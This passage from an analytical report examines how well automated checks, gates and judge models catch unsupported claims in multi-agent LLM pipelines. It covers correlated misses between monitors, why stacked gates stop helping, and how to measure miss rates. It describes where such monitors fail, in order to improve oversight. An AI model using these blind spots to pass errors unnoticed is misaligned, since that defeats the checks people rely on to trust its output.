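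On average, the models flagged 76% to 86% of the altered trajectories, depending on how obvious the error was. But they identified the turn containing the error in only 56% of cases when it was obvious, 47% when it was moderate and 45% when it was subtle. The paper's main results give higher figures for locating the error, up to 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in English, because they count only trajectories that the model flagged.

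Even the detection rates overstate how well the models can tell flawed trajectories from sound ones. Half of the test trajectories were unaltered, and the models' average accuracy was 68% in English and only 51% in Chinese, so they must have flagged many unaltered trajectories too. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never answered "uncertain" and scored exactly 50%, the same score a model would get by flagging everything.

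A reviewer's accuracy on planted errors may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on natural ones. Qiu and colleagues ran the same models on AgentHallu, whose errors arose naturally. Models that caught more planted errors in English also tended to catch more natural ones, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation for overall accuracy, which also depends on false alarms, was only 0.17.

### Guesses, disagreements and missing evidence

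An accuracy of 24% or 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would do. If the first fault usually comes in the last step, a rule that always names the last step will score well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the positional lift:

L = reviewer's accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule

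Each positional rule always names the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. L must be reliably above zero to show that a reviewer benefits from the content. AgentHallu's comparison with random guessing is a less demanding test, because a positional rule can beat random guessing when faults tend to occur in the same place.

People also find it hard to agree on where a long trajectory went wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked the critical error in 486 failed trajectories. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 on tasks averaging 29 steps but 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120 steps. Some of the model answers scored as wrong on long trajectories may therefore be defensible.

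A reviewer can also fail because the log lacks the necessary information. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) planted faults in agent runs and gave five models either the full log or one of several restricted versions. With a restricted log, the models still detected nearly every failure, because the later steps and the final status showed a problem, but they almost never named the step where it began. With the full log, they named the right step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model, and four of the five did well.

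The scores with full logs may be high partly because the faults were planted, which can make them easier to trace than natural ones. But the sharp drop in scores with restricted logs suggests that developers should decide what to record before anything goes wrong. According to the study, locating a fault depends on information that connects each decision to its sources and its later effects. In the Boeing pipeline, a log of only the agents' messages would show the wrong cost figure passing from one agent to the next. Without the filing, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the researcher had misread it or had copied a figure that was already wrong.

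## Where in a pipeline should claims be checked, and do several checks add up?

A check at a handoff can stop an unsupported claim before the next step builds on it, so nobody has to trace it back through a long log. But every check takes time and can raise false alarms, so a developer has to decide which handoffs need one and whether three checks catch much more than one.

### How a wrong figure becomes harder to find

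Singh and Pawar ran their four-agent pipeline on 140 questions about company filings. They altered two or three numbers in each of the researcher agent's outputs, 346 in all, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The Boeing figure, which is 12.8% too high, is slightly subtler than anything in the test.)

Two detectors then examined the text after each agent. One was GPT-4o acting as a judge without sources. The other was a number matcher that used no language model and compared the figures in the text with the correct answer, passages from the filing, and the researcher's output before the alteration.

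In the Boeing example, a matcher can compare the researcher's cost figure directly with the true one. The analyst's rise of 8.3% is harder to check because the filing may not state that percentage, so a checker has to find the costs for both years and redo the calculation. A checker that is given only the approved prose has to separate the claims in the writer's sentence before it can check either number.

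The last column of the table comes from a separate run without any checks.

| Text after | GPT-4o judge found | Matcher found | At least one found | Altered figures still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 60.7% |

By the end of the pipeline, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors invisible. They add that every error was detectable at the first stage, but their 97.7% detection rate there means that about eight escaped both detectors.

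A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that some of the errors that "escaped" detection may have been missing from the final text. Without any checks, 39% of the altered figures had disappeared by that point (last column). That run used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents' model, while the detection test used GPT-4o mini, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Conclusions based on the missing figures could also remain in the text.

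The judge's scores are also hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures it flagged. A judge that flagged half of all figures at random would find about half of the altered ones, which is roughly the share GPT-4o found at the last stage.

### Gates against a check at the end

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one ran a number matcher after the last agent, and one ran the same matcher at each of the three handoffs. When the matcher at a handoff found a wrong figure, it attached a correction and an instruction for the next agent to use it.

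| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than having one at all. But its end check ran after the last agent and nothing acted on the findings, so the check couldn't change the report. The survival rate would have been about the same even if the check had found every error. The 2.3-point difference in survival rate between this version and the one with no check is probably due to chance.

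The experiment therefore shows that a check has to be able to correct something, but it provides little evidence on whether late detection works. In the earlier test, a very similar matcher still found 67.1% of the altered figures after the last agent. Repairing all of those would have left at most 33%. The gates would probably still have done better, but by roughly 17 points instead of 42. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different models.

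The design also favors the first gate, because Singh and Pawar planted every error in the researcher's output, immediately before that gate. In real work, the analyst can also miscalculate and the writer can invent a cause. The first gate can't catch either mistake because it runs before both agents.

The gates also had the benchmark's reference answers, which a deployed system often lacks. A deployed gate might have the filing, but it would have to match each claim to one of the filing's many figures. The system in *Maat* (2026) instead checks each handoff against written rules, which can catch problems such as a patient's identity changing between agents. It can reject only what its rules cover, so it would probably pass the invented cause in the Boeing report.

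The gates added about 0.9 seconds per run, but their effect on internal consistency is uncertain. Singh and Pawar report that the version with gates scored 0.51 points lower than the version with the end check. But the end-check version scored 0.28 points higher than the one with no check, even though the end check changed nothing. The version with gates scored only 0.23 points lower than the one with no check, so the reported loss may be mostly noise.

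A clearer problem is that in 87 of the 266 cases the gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without supplying the right one. Singh and Pawar also report that only 1 of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. This is the share of interventions that were mistaken, rather than a false-alarm rate, which would be the share of correct values that were rejected. Because 266 is also the number of altered figures the gates caught, the count of interventions may leave out false alarms on other figures.

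There is still a good argument for checking early. If a gate corrects the researcher's cost figure, the analyst can calculate the right change from it. A late check has to find and repair every statement that depends on the error.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the altered figures. Multiplying these rates suggests that 10.6% would get past all three, but 23.1% did.

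The first gate caught 261 of the 346 altered figures. The other two caught only five of the remaining 85, raising the share caught from 75.4% to 76.9%. Singh and Pawar compare their predicted 10.6% with the 16.2% that survived in the final report. But the agents dropped some figures without prompting from a gate, so the prediction should be compared with the 23.1% that all three gates missed.

Miss rates multiply only if each one describes the errors that earlier gates missed. Write M₁ for a miss by the first gate, and so on, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

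P(all three miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

The second gate's 48.3% miss rate covers all the altered figures, including those the first gate had already caught. The later two gates together missed 80 of the 85 figures that the first gate missed, or 94%. Multiplying the first gate's 24.6% miss rate by 94% gives the observed combined miss rate of 23.1%.

The gates probably failed together because they all used the same matcher. If it fails to match "71200" in a table of millions to "$71.2B" at one handoff, it will fail at the next one too.

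For two checks, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rule in terms of each check's own miss rate, m₁ and m₂, and the correlation ρ between their misses:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The detector from the start of this report missed 10 of 50 unsupported claims (20%), and a second detector that also misses 20% could be added.

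| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Claims missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 4 or 5 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% | 10 |

If a flag from either detector is enough to stop a claim, the two together never miss more unsupported claims than the better detector does alone. But if each detector wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, the two together may wrongly flag up to 4%. Stopping a claim only when both detectors flag it, as Ren's two-pass check of medical answers does, reduces false alarms but increases misses.

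### Do language models miss the same claims?

Singh and Pawar's data offer a test of whether several checks add up. They had four models judge the researcher's altered output without sources, and published how many of the 346 errors each pair of models missed. The expected rates below are calculated from each model's own miss rate.

| Pair of judges | Miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
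|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% and 27.5% | 13.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.5% and 24.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B | 27.5% and 13.0% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B | 24.3% and 13.0% | 3.2% | 7.2% |

In these pairs, both judges missed the same error 1.6 to 2.4 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. A second model still helped, since DeepSeek caught 20 of the 45 errors that Qwen missed, but Singh and Pawar don't say how many false alarms it would have added.

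Some errors were harder for every model to catch. All but Llama caught at least 95% of the altered percentages, which were often implausible, but only 70% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which were often plausible.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one text follows from another. This is also the central task of many detectors that check claims against evidence. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51.

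Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%.

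The test set may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Kohli used many items on which people also disagree and treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Mistakes don't necessarily become more independent as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

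Using a model from another family is the usual remedy for shared blind spots, but the two models can still miss the same false claims. Ren goes too far in arguing that the medical audit shares no blind spot with the systems it checks because GPT-5 comes from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families, using probes on the models' activations to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

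Using a different kind of model for a second check doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models such as Jev tended to make the same mistakes as language models when grading against a rubric.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test with 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

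Shared mistakes also affect which claims a developer should check when the number of checks is limited. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when it is a bad idea to check the claims on which agents disagree. In the model, nine agents vote on a verdict. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same flawed evidence.

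If the flawed evidence misleads each agent 80% of the time, checking the closest votes works best. If it misleads each agent 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. With enough checks for about a quarter of cases, checking unanimous verdicts first then leaves 6.7% of all verdicts wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks and 10.0% for checking the closest votes. These results are calculated and weren't tested on real agents, but they show that when agents share a source, strong agreement can be a reason to check a claim.

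### How quickly extra gates stop helping

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a series of gates that tend to miss some of the same errors. In Han's main example, each gate alone misses 30% of errors, and the correlation between any two gates' misses is 0.3. The table is calculated from Han's formulas.

| Number of gates | All miss, if independent | All miss, correlated | Miss rate of the last gate on errors that reach it, correlated |
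|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

Each gate removes the errors that are easy to catch, so later gates receive a growing proportion of difficult ones. They therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that reach them, even though the gates themselves are no worse. If all the gates miss the same 5% of errors, for example, the miss rate can't fall below 5% however many gates there are.

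Extra gates can also make the accepted answers less reliable. Each gate may reject some correct answers, and Han shows that reliability eventually falls if repeated checks reject correct answers at a higher rate than the remaining errors. Han therefore recommends changing the model, the kind of check or the source of evidence instead of adding more of the same gates.

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the safeguards in real agent systems fail independently enough for several layers to provide real assurance.

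### Combining different kinds of check

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) proposes CHARM, a system of three monitors for agents that search and reason in several stages. After each stage, an entailment model compares the output with the evidence the agent first retrieved. A second monitor looks for shifts in meaning between stages, and a third looks for unexplained rises in the model's confidence. CHARM adds their warning scores, weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and halts the work if the total reaches 0.55. It can then search again, have a second agent verify the claim, or return to an earlier stage.

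Mishra planted errors in 1,500 trajectories of a GPT-4o agent answering questions that require several facts. Some of the errors were false documents substituted for the best search result, while others were hedges deleted from the agent's output. CHARM detected 89.4% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the clean trajectories. (Mishra gives the number of clean trajectories as 500, but the four sets add up to 600.)

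The 89.4% detection rate counts only errors that CHARM flagged no later than one stage after they were planted. CHARM flagged every planted error before the final answer, which suggests that the errors were fairly easy to detect. Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 trajectories that had gone wrong without any planted error. It missed 12 of them (24%, 95% confidence interval about 14% to 37%). All 12 errors arose in the final stage, after the last point CHARM monitors. Checking earlier stages therefore doesn't remove the need to check the finished report.

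The misses of CHARM's three monitors were closer to independent than those of Singh and Pawar's gates. On one set of questions, the monitors missed 38.8%, 45.3% and 61.7% of errors when used alone. If those misses were independent, the three together would miss 10.8% of errors, but they actually missed 13.9%. This makes sense if the monitors respond to different signs of error.

But under the published rule, no single monitor can halt the work, because the largest weight is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.55. The single-monitor results in the comparison must therefore come from some other rule, which Mishra doesn't describe.

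The monitors added 215 milliseconds per stage. Repairs took more time or computing, from about 320 milliseconds for a new search to twice the computing for a second agent.

### Keeping a record of which claims are confirmed

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, place a checking layer between agents. The layer splits each message into claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. It accepts claims that follow from the graph. If a claim contradicts the graph, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the agent that wrote it, along with the conflicting evidence.

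All other claims are uncertain, and the developer chooses whether the layer passes them on with a label, looks up only those from influential agents such as coordinators, or looks up all of them. The lookups use GPT-4o mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

The test covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, with 20 tasks in each area and one planted false claim in each run. The table averages the results over three agent frameworks and compares the layer with agents that reviewed their own messages instead.

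| Method | Final output free of the planted claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per usable run | Time per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Layer, uncertain claims labeled | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Layer, influential agents' uncertain claims looked up | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Layer, all uncertain claims looked up | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

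These are success rates for whole runs, so the remaining 6% to 11% isn't a detector's miss rate. The layer may have flagged a claim that an agent used anyway, or an agent may have dropped a claim that the layer missed. The averages also hide weaker results. In one framework, with one wording of the planted claim, the cheapest setting kept the claim out of only 58% of final outputs.

Labeling uncertain claims worked nearly as well as looking them up, perhaps because many planted claims, such as a changed data source, conflicted with the task's instructions. A claim about an obscure company might not conflict with anything in the graph, and then only a lookup could settle it.

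Xie and colleagues report a miss rate for the small entailment model that decides which claims pass immediately. It wrongly passed 2.3% of the statements that didn't follow from the evidence, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o mini. These percentages would fit a test of only 52 statements, in which the small model wrongly passed one and GPT-4o mini nine. On those numbers, the small model also passed only four of the eight statements that did follow, so its low miss rate came partly from caution.

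A further test by Xie and colleagues supports the point about Singh and Pawar's end check. When the layer could detect bad claims but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% without the layer. That version also used more than twice as many tokens as the versions that lacked claim splitting or detection.

Their results also suggest where to check claims when agents don't work in a simple chain. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator's instructions spread to every agent, while an error planted in a worker's instructions had an average infection rate of 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. Looking up only the uncertain claims of influential agents takes advantage of this difference. It kept nearly as many outputs clean as looking up every claim, and used about half the tokens.

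## How is a miss rate measured, and can the figure be trusted?

Xie and colleagues planted the false claims themselves, so they knew which ones had reached the final output. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which claims are unsupported. People can check the claims a detector flags and work out how many flags are correct, but this doesn't reveal the misses, which are among the claims the detector accepted.

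In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) ran a claim-checking system in four configurations, three times each, and a doctor confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations among the claims it flagged. Together, the four configurations caught all 59, but this doesn't show a miss rate of zero, because a hallucination could get onto the list only if at least one run had flagged it. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the list, and even those figures are too high, because the list leaves out every error that no run flagged. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) call this problem by an older statistical term, verification bias.

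There are three main ways to find the misses.

| Method | How it finds misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors | Researchers know where each error is | Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones |
| Label everything | People judge every claim, whatever the detector decided | Real errors are rare, and people make mistakes |
| Audit accepted claims | People judge a random sample of the claims that passed | A small sample contains few misses, so the estimate is imprecise |

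### Planted errors

Qiu and colleagues planted errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, and differ between models. By planting errors, researchers can produce as many as they need and know exactly where each one is.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compared planted and real errors in one system. In that system, a language model answers questions by querying a database, and a set of checks withholds any answer that scores too low. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The checks withheld every answer that used a nonexistent table, joined tables badly, treated a placeholder code as a value or gave a wrong number. They withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with subtler errors, such as answering only part of the question. But they withheld only 43.7%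 of the 410 wrong answers the model produced on its own. The miss rate was about 11% on planted errors and 56% on real ones.

The checks withheld 43.7% of real wrong answers, but they also withheld 35.7% of correct ones, so they did little to distinguish the two. Planted errors were easier to catch because the checks were designed to catch those kinds of errors. Real wrong answers were often valid queries that answered a slightly different question.

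The measured miss rate may also depend on the kind of error planted. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions in documents and 6 of 12 changes that reversed a statement's meaning. Twelve of each is too few to establish a difference, and eight of the absurd insertions used the same phrase, "dolphin choir".

*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a much larger contrast. Its detector measures how close an answer is in meaning to the source text, with a threshold set to catch 95% of hallucinations. The detector raised no false alarms when the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, but it also flagged every sound answer when the hallucinations came from ChatGPT and were mostly subtle rewordings or plausible inferences.

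Planted errors can also be harder to detect than real ones. The fine-tuned detector that Lin and colleagues tested missed 11% of planted errors in peer reviews but none of the 20 real ones, a small sample. A miss rate on planted errors is therefore hard to convert into a miss rate for real use, even if the direction of the bias is usually predictable.

Comparing miss rates across benchmarks is also risky because, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, benchmarks differ in where their errors come from, what counts as an error and how much text gets a single label. In their illustration, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences.

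### Labelling everything

If people label every claim regardless of the detector's verdicts, the labels include the errors it missed. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Lin and colleagues' experts had to check 1,161 reviews to find the 20 real hallucinations.

The measurement also works only if the labels are right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists judge claims in long, AI-written research reports. The specialists were PhD students who had published in the relevant fields. Each proposed research questions, chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, and judged a sample of claims from each. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers. A planted error appeared in 120 of them, and the other 23 were narrow, well-supported statements.

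The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because most of them were unsupported. Their score means they accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many supported claims they wrongly rejected. This miss rate is no better than that of many automatic detectors in this report.

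Wrong labels can badly distort a miss rate when unsupported claims are rare. In the worked case of 1,000 claims, the detector misses 10 of 50 unsupported claims, a miss rate of 20%. Suppose labellers also wrongly mark 19 (2%) of the 950 supported claims as unsupported. The detector rightly passes nearly all of those 19, so it now appears to miss about 29 of 69, and its measured miss rate rises to about 42%. If labellers overlook the same unsupported claims as the detector, the measured rate is too low.

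Labels can also be unreliable when a model produces them. Venkat and Anjali used GPT-5.4 to label answers. When they relabelled the same answers with a rebuilt procedure, the number counted as wrong fell from 410 of 1,515 to about 250 of 1,441.

### Labels that can change

Huang and colleagues make the labels revisable. Each label comes with a written rationale. When a detector's verdict differs from the label, the detector submits its verdict with evidence. An auditor, either a specialist or another model, compares the two rationales and changes the label if the detector's is stronger. The researchers then score the detector against the updated labels and link every published score to a particular version of the benchmark.

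They tried this with the same specialists as auditors and a stronger detector in each round.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of total expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

People were evidently much better at judging between two arguments than at checking a claim from scratch. The specialists also usually resisted bad advice. In the first audit, the specialist had been right and the detector wrong on 16.1% of all the hidden claims, but the specialist switched to the wrong answer on only 2.8%.

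However, the procedure rechecks a label only when a detector disagrees with it. In the first audit, the specialist and the detector were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and none of those labels were corrected. When both accept an unsupported claim, the benchmark counts the detector's miss as a correct verdict.

The labels may also shift towards the verdicts of the detectors used to revise them. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 scored 87.2% on the finished benchmark, but it had helped to revise the labels in the last round. Huang and colleagues recognize this risk and plan a new expert audit whenever cumulative changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts. The hidden claims are a useful independent check, but most contain planted errors, so the specialists' accuracy on natural errors may differ from 90.9%.

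### Auditing a sample of accepted claims

Auditors look for misses directly by taking a random sample of the claims that a detector accepted and counting how many are wrong. Masimov and colleagues' cardiology study shows how to do this with only 100 expert judgments.

In one system, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1 mini split each answer into claims and compared the general medical claims with five retrieved guideline passages. The system rewrote any claim that the passages seemed to refute. Across all runs, it flagged 606 claims before any rewriting, and 284 of them (47%) were hallucinations.

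For the audit, the researchers drew 300 claims that the system had judged supported. GPT-5.4, acting as a second detector, judged the same claims and disagreed on 11. An internist reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

| Accepted claims | Number in sample | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated wrong in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) | 6.5 |
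| Second model disagreed | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) | 3 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 5 | 9.5 (3.2%) |

The internist reviewed every disputed claim but fewer than a third of the others, so the estimate has to weight each group by its share of the 300:

(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. Simply dividing 5 by 100 would give 5%, about 1.6 times too high. (The paper says that this mistake would overstate the rate roughly threefold, which doesn't match its own figures.)

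Disputed claims were 12 times as likely to be wrong as claims on which both models agreed, so they are a sensible place to start a review. But the agreed claims contained about two-thirds of the estimated errors, which an audit limited to disputed claims would miss.

Choi and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of labels among such groups. They estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, grouping its answers by stated confidence. With 200 labels, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when every group got the same number of labels. The confidence scores didn't need to be accurate, because they were used only to sort the answers into groups.

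### From errors among accepted claims to a miss rate

Masimov and colleagues call their 3.2% a miss rate, but it is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which statisticians call the false omission rate. To get a miss rate, divide the accepted errors by all the wrong claims, flagged or not:

miss rate = wrong claims accepted ÷ (wrong claims accepted + wrong claims flagged)

The system accepted 14,274 claims, of which an estimated 3.2%, or about 452, were wrong. It also flagged 284 hallucinations, so its miss rate is about 452 ÷ 736, or 61%. The confidence interval for the number of wrong claims accepted runs from 95 to 963, which gives miss rates from 25% to 77%.

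Multiplying the miss rate by prevalence and dividing by the share of claims accepted gives the share of accepted claims that are wrong. In the worked case of 1,000 claims, this is 5% × 20% ÷ 94.1%, or 1.1%. This figure can look reassuring simply because errors are rare. If the cardiology system had flagged nothing, only about 5% of its accepted claims would have been wrong, compared with 3.2% with the detector.

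The 61% is a rough estimate. The internist judged whether accepted claims were clinically correct, while the 284 flagged hallucinations were claims that contradicted the guidelines. The same claim could also appear in several runs. The system let through claims it couldn't verify, and the audit didn't sample those. Many of them may be unsupported in this report's sense, even if they are true.

The audit also changes how to read the study's main result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors the detector was still flagging when the system finished. It leaves out the errors the detector had accepted, an estimated 452 across 1,920 answers, or nearly one for every four answers.

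### How many claims are enough

A test can find no misses at all and still say little, if it contains few unsupported claims. Suppose that a detector's true miss rate is m, and that it faces n claims known to be unsupported. If the misses are independent, the probability that it catches all of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below m, this probability must be at most 5%. Solving for n gives

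n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m), or about 3 ÷ m

The last column of the table is for the case where nobody knows which claims are unsupported, so people have to find them by labelling randomly chosen claims.

| Miss rate to rule out | Unsupported claims needed, with no miss | Random claims to label at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 11,960 |

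To show that a detector's miss rate is below 0.5%, a developer needs to test it on about 600 unsupported claims and find no misses. If 5% of claims are unsupported, finding 600 means labelling about 12,000 claims. At the 1.7% prevalence that Lin and colleagues found in peer reviews, it would mean labelling about 35,000 reviews.

These figures are minimums because they assume the detector misses nothing. If it misses one claim, showing that its miss rate is below 0.5% takes about 950 unsupported claims instead of 598. A good detector can also fail the test by chance. If its true miss rate is 0.25%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 598.

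Labelling only accepted claims hardly reduces the work. At the worked case's false-alarm rate, a miss rate of 0.5% would leave one unsupported claim in about 3,700 accepted claims. Ruling out a higher miss rate would take about 11,200 labels.

The formula also treats every claim as independent evidence. Claims from one report often share a source or a mistake, so 600 claims from 20 reports provide less evidence than 600 claims from 600 reports. Huang and colleagues allow for this by using whole reports as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

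### Five verifiers, five answers

Many researchers let a model decide which claims are unsupported because there are so many to label. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on which model decides. Four open models wrote cited answers to research questions in three set-ups, two of them based on the literature-research agents OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five detectors, which the paper calls verifiers, then judged the same citations.

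The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Differences between the set-ups explain part of that range, but even on identical outputs the rate varied three- to sixfold depending on the verifier. According to the paper, showing the verifier only the beginning of each passage would also inflate the rate severalfold.

Goo and colleagues also ran the five verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset with human labels. In 71 of these pairs, the passage didn't support the claim.

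| Verifier | Unsupported citations missed | Supported citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a small model trained to check citations | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier | 3% | 75% |

In the paper's own table, "recall" is the share of supported citations that a verifier accepts, so subtracting it from 100% gives the false-alarm rate, not the miss rate. AttrScore's figures are also slightly off because the researchers chose its prompt using these pairs. On 802 other pairs, AttrScore missed 52% of unsupported citations and rejected 6% of supported ones.

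Most of the differences between verifiers come from where each one sets its threshold. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI separate supported from unsupported citations about equally well, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, so a high rate of "unsupported" citations may only reflect a strict verifier.

The verifiers also disagreed about individual citations. The agreement figures for 300 citations from the agents' answers imply that AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa-NLI 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o shared only 5 flags. DeBERTa-NLI also flagged 9 of AttrScore's 13, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness. Nobody labelled these 300 citations, so there is no way to tell which flags were right.

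In principle, a researcher can correct for a verifier's errors. Choi and colleagues use a formula that, in this report's terms, is

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

In the worked case, the detector flags 5.9% of claims, so the formula gives (5.9% − 2%) ÷ (100% − 20% − 2%), or 5%, which is the correct prevalence. But when applied to Goo and colleagues' results, the formula gives a negative prevalence for GPT-4o, AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI, which is impossible. GPT-4o flagged 6.7% of the 300 citations, far fewer than if it had rejected 54% of the supported ones, as it did on SciFact. The three detectors' false-alarm rates on SciFact evidently don't apply to the agents' answers, and there is little reason to assume that their miss rates do.

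Even when the correction works, it seldom saves human effort, because people must label claims to measure the verifier's error rates. Choi and colleagues tested 56 model-judge pairings on each of two benchmarks. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in 6 pairings on one benchmark and in none on the other.

SciFact's human labels aren't perfect either. Huang and colleagues checked the 29 SciFact claims, out of 188, where their detector disagreed with the label, and found that the supplied abstract didn't justify the label in 12 of them. GPT-4o's 8% miss rate is only 6 citations out of 71, so a few wrong labels could change it considerably.

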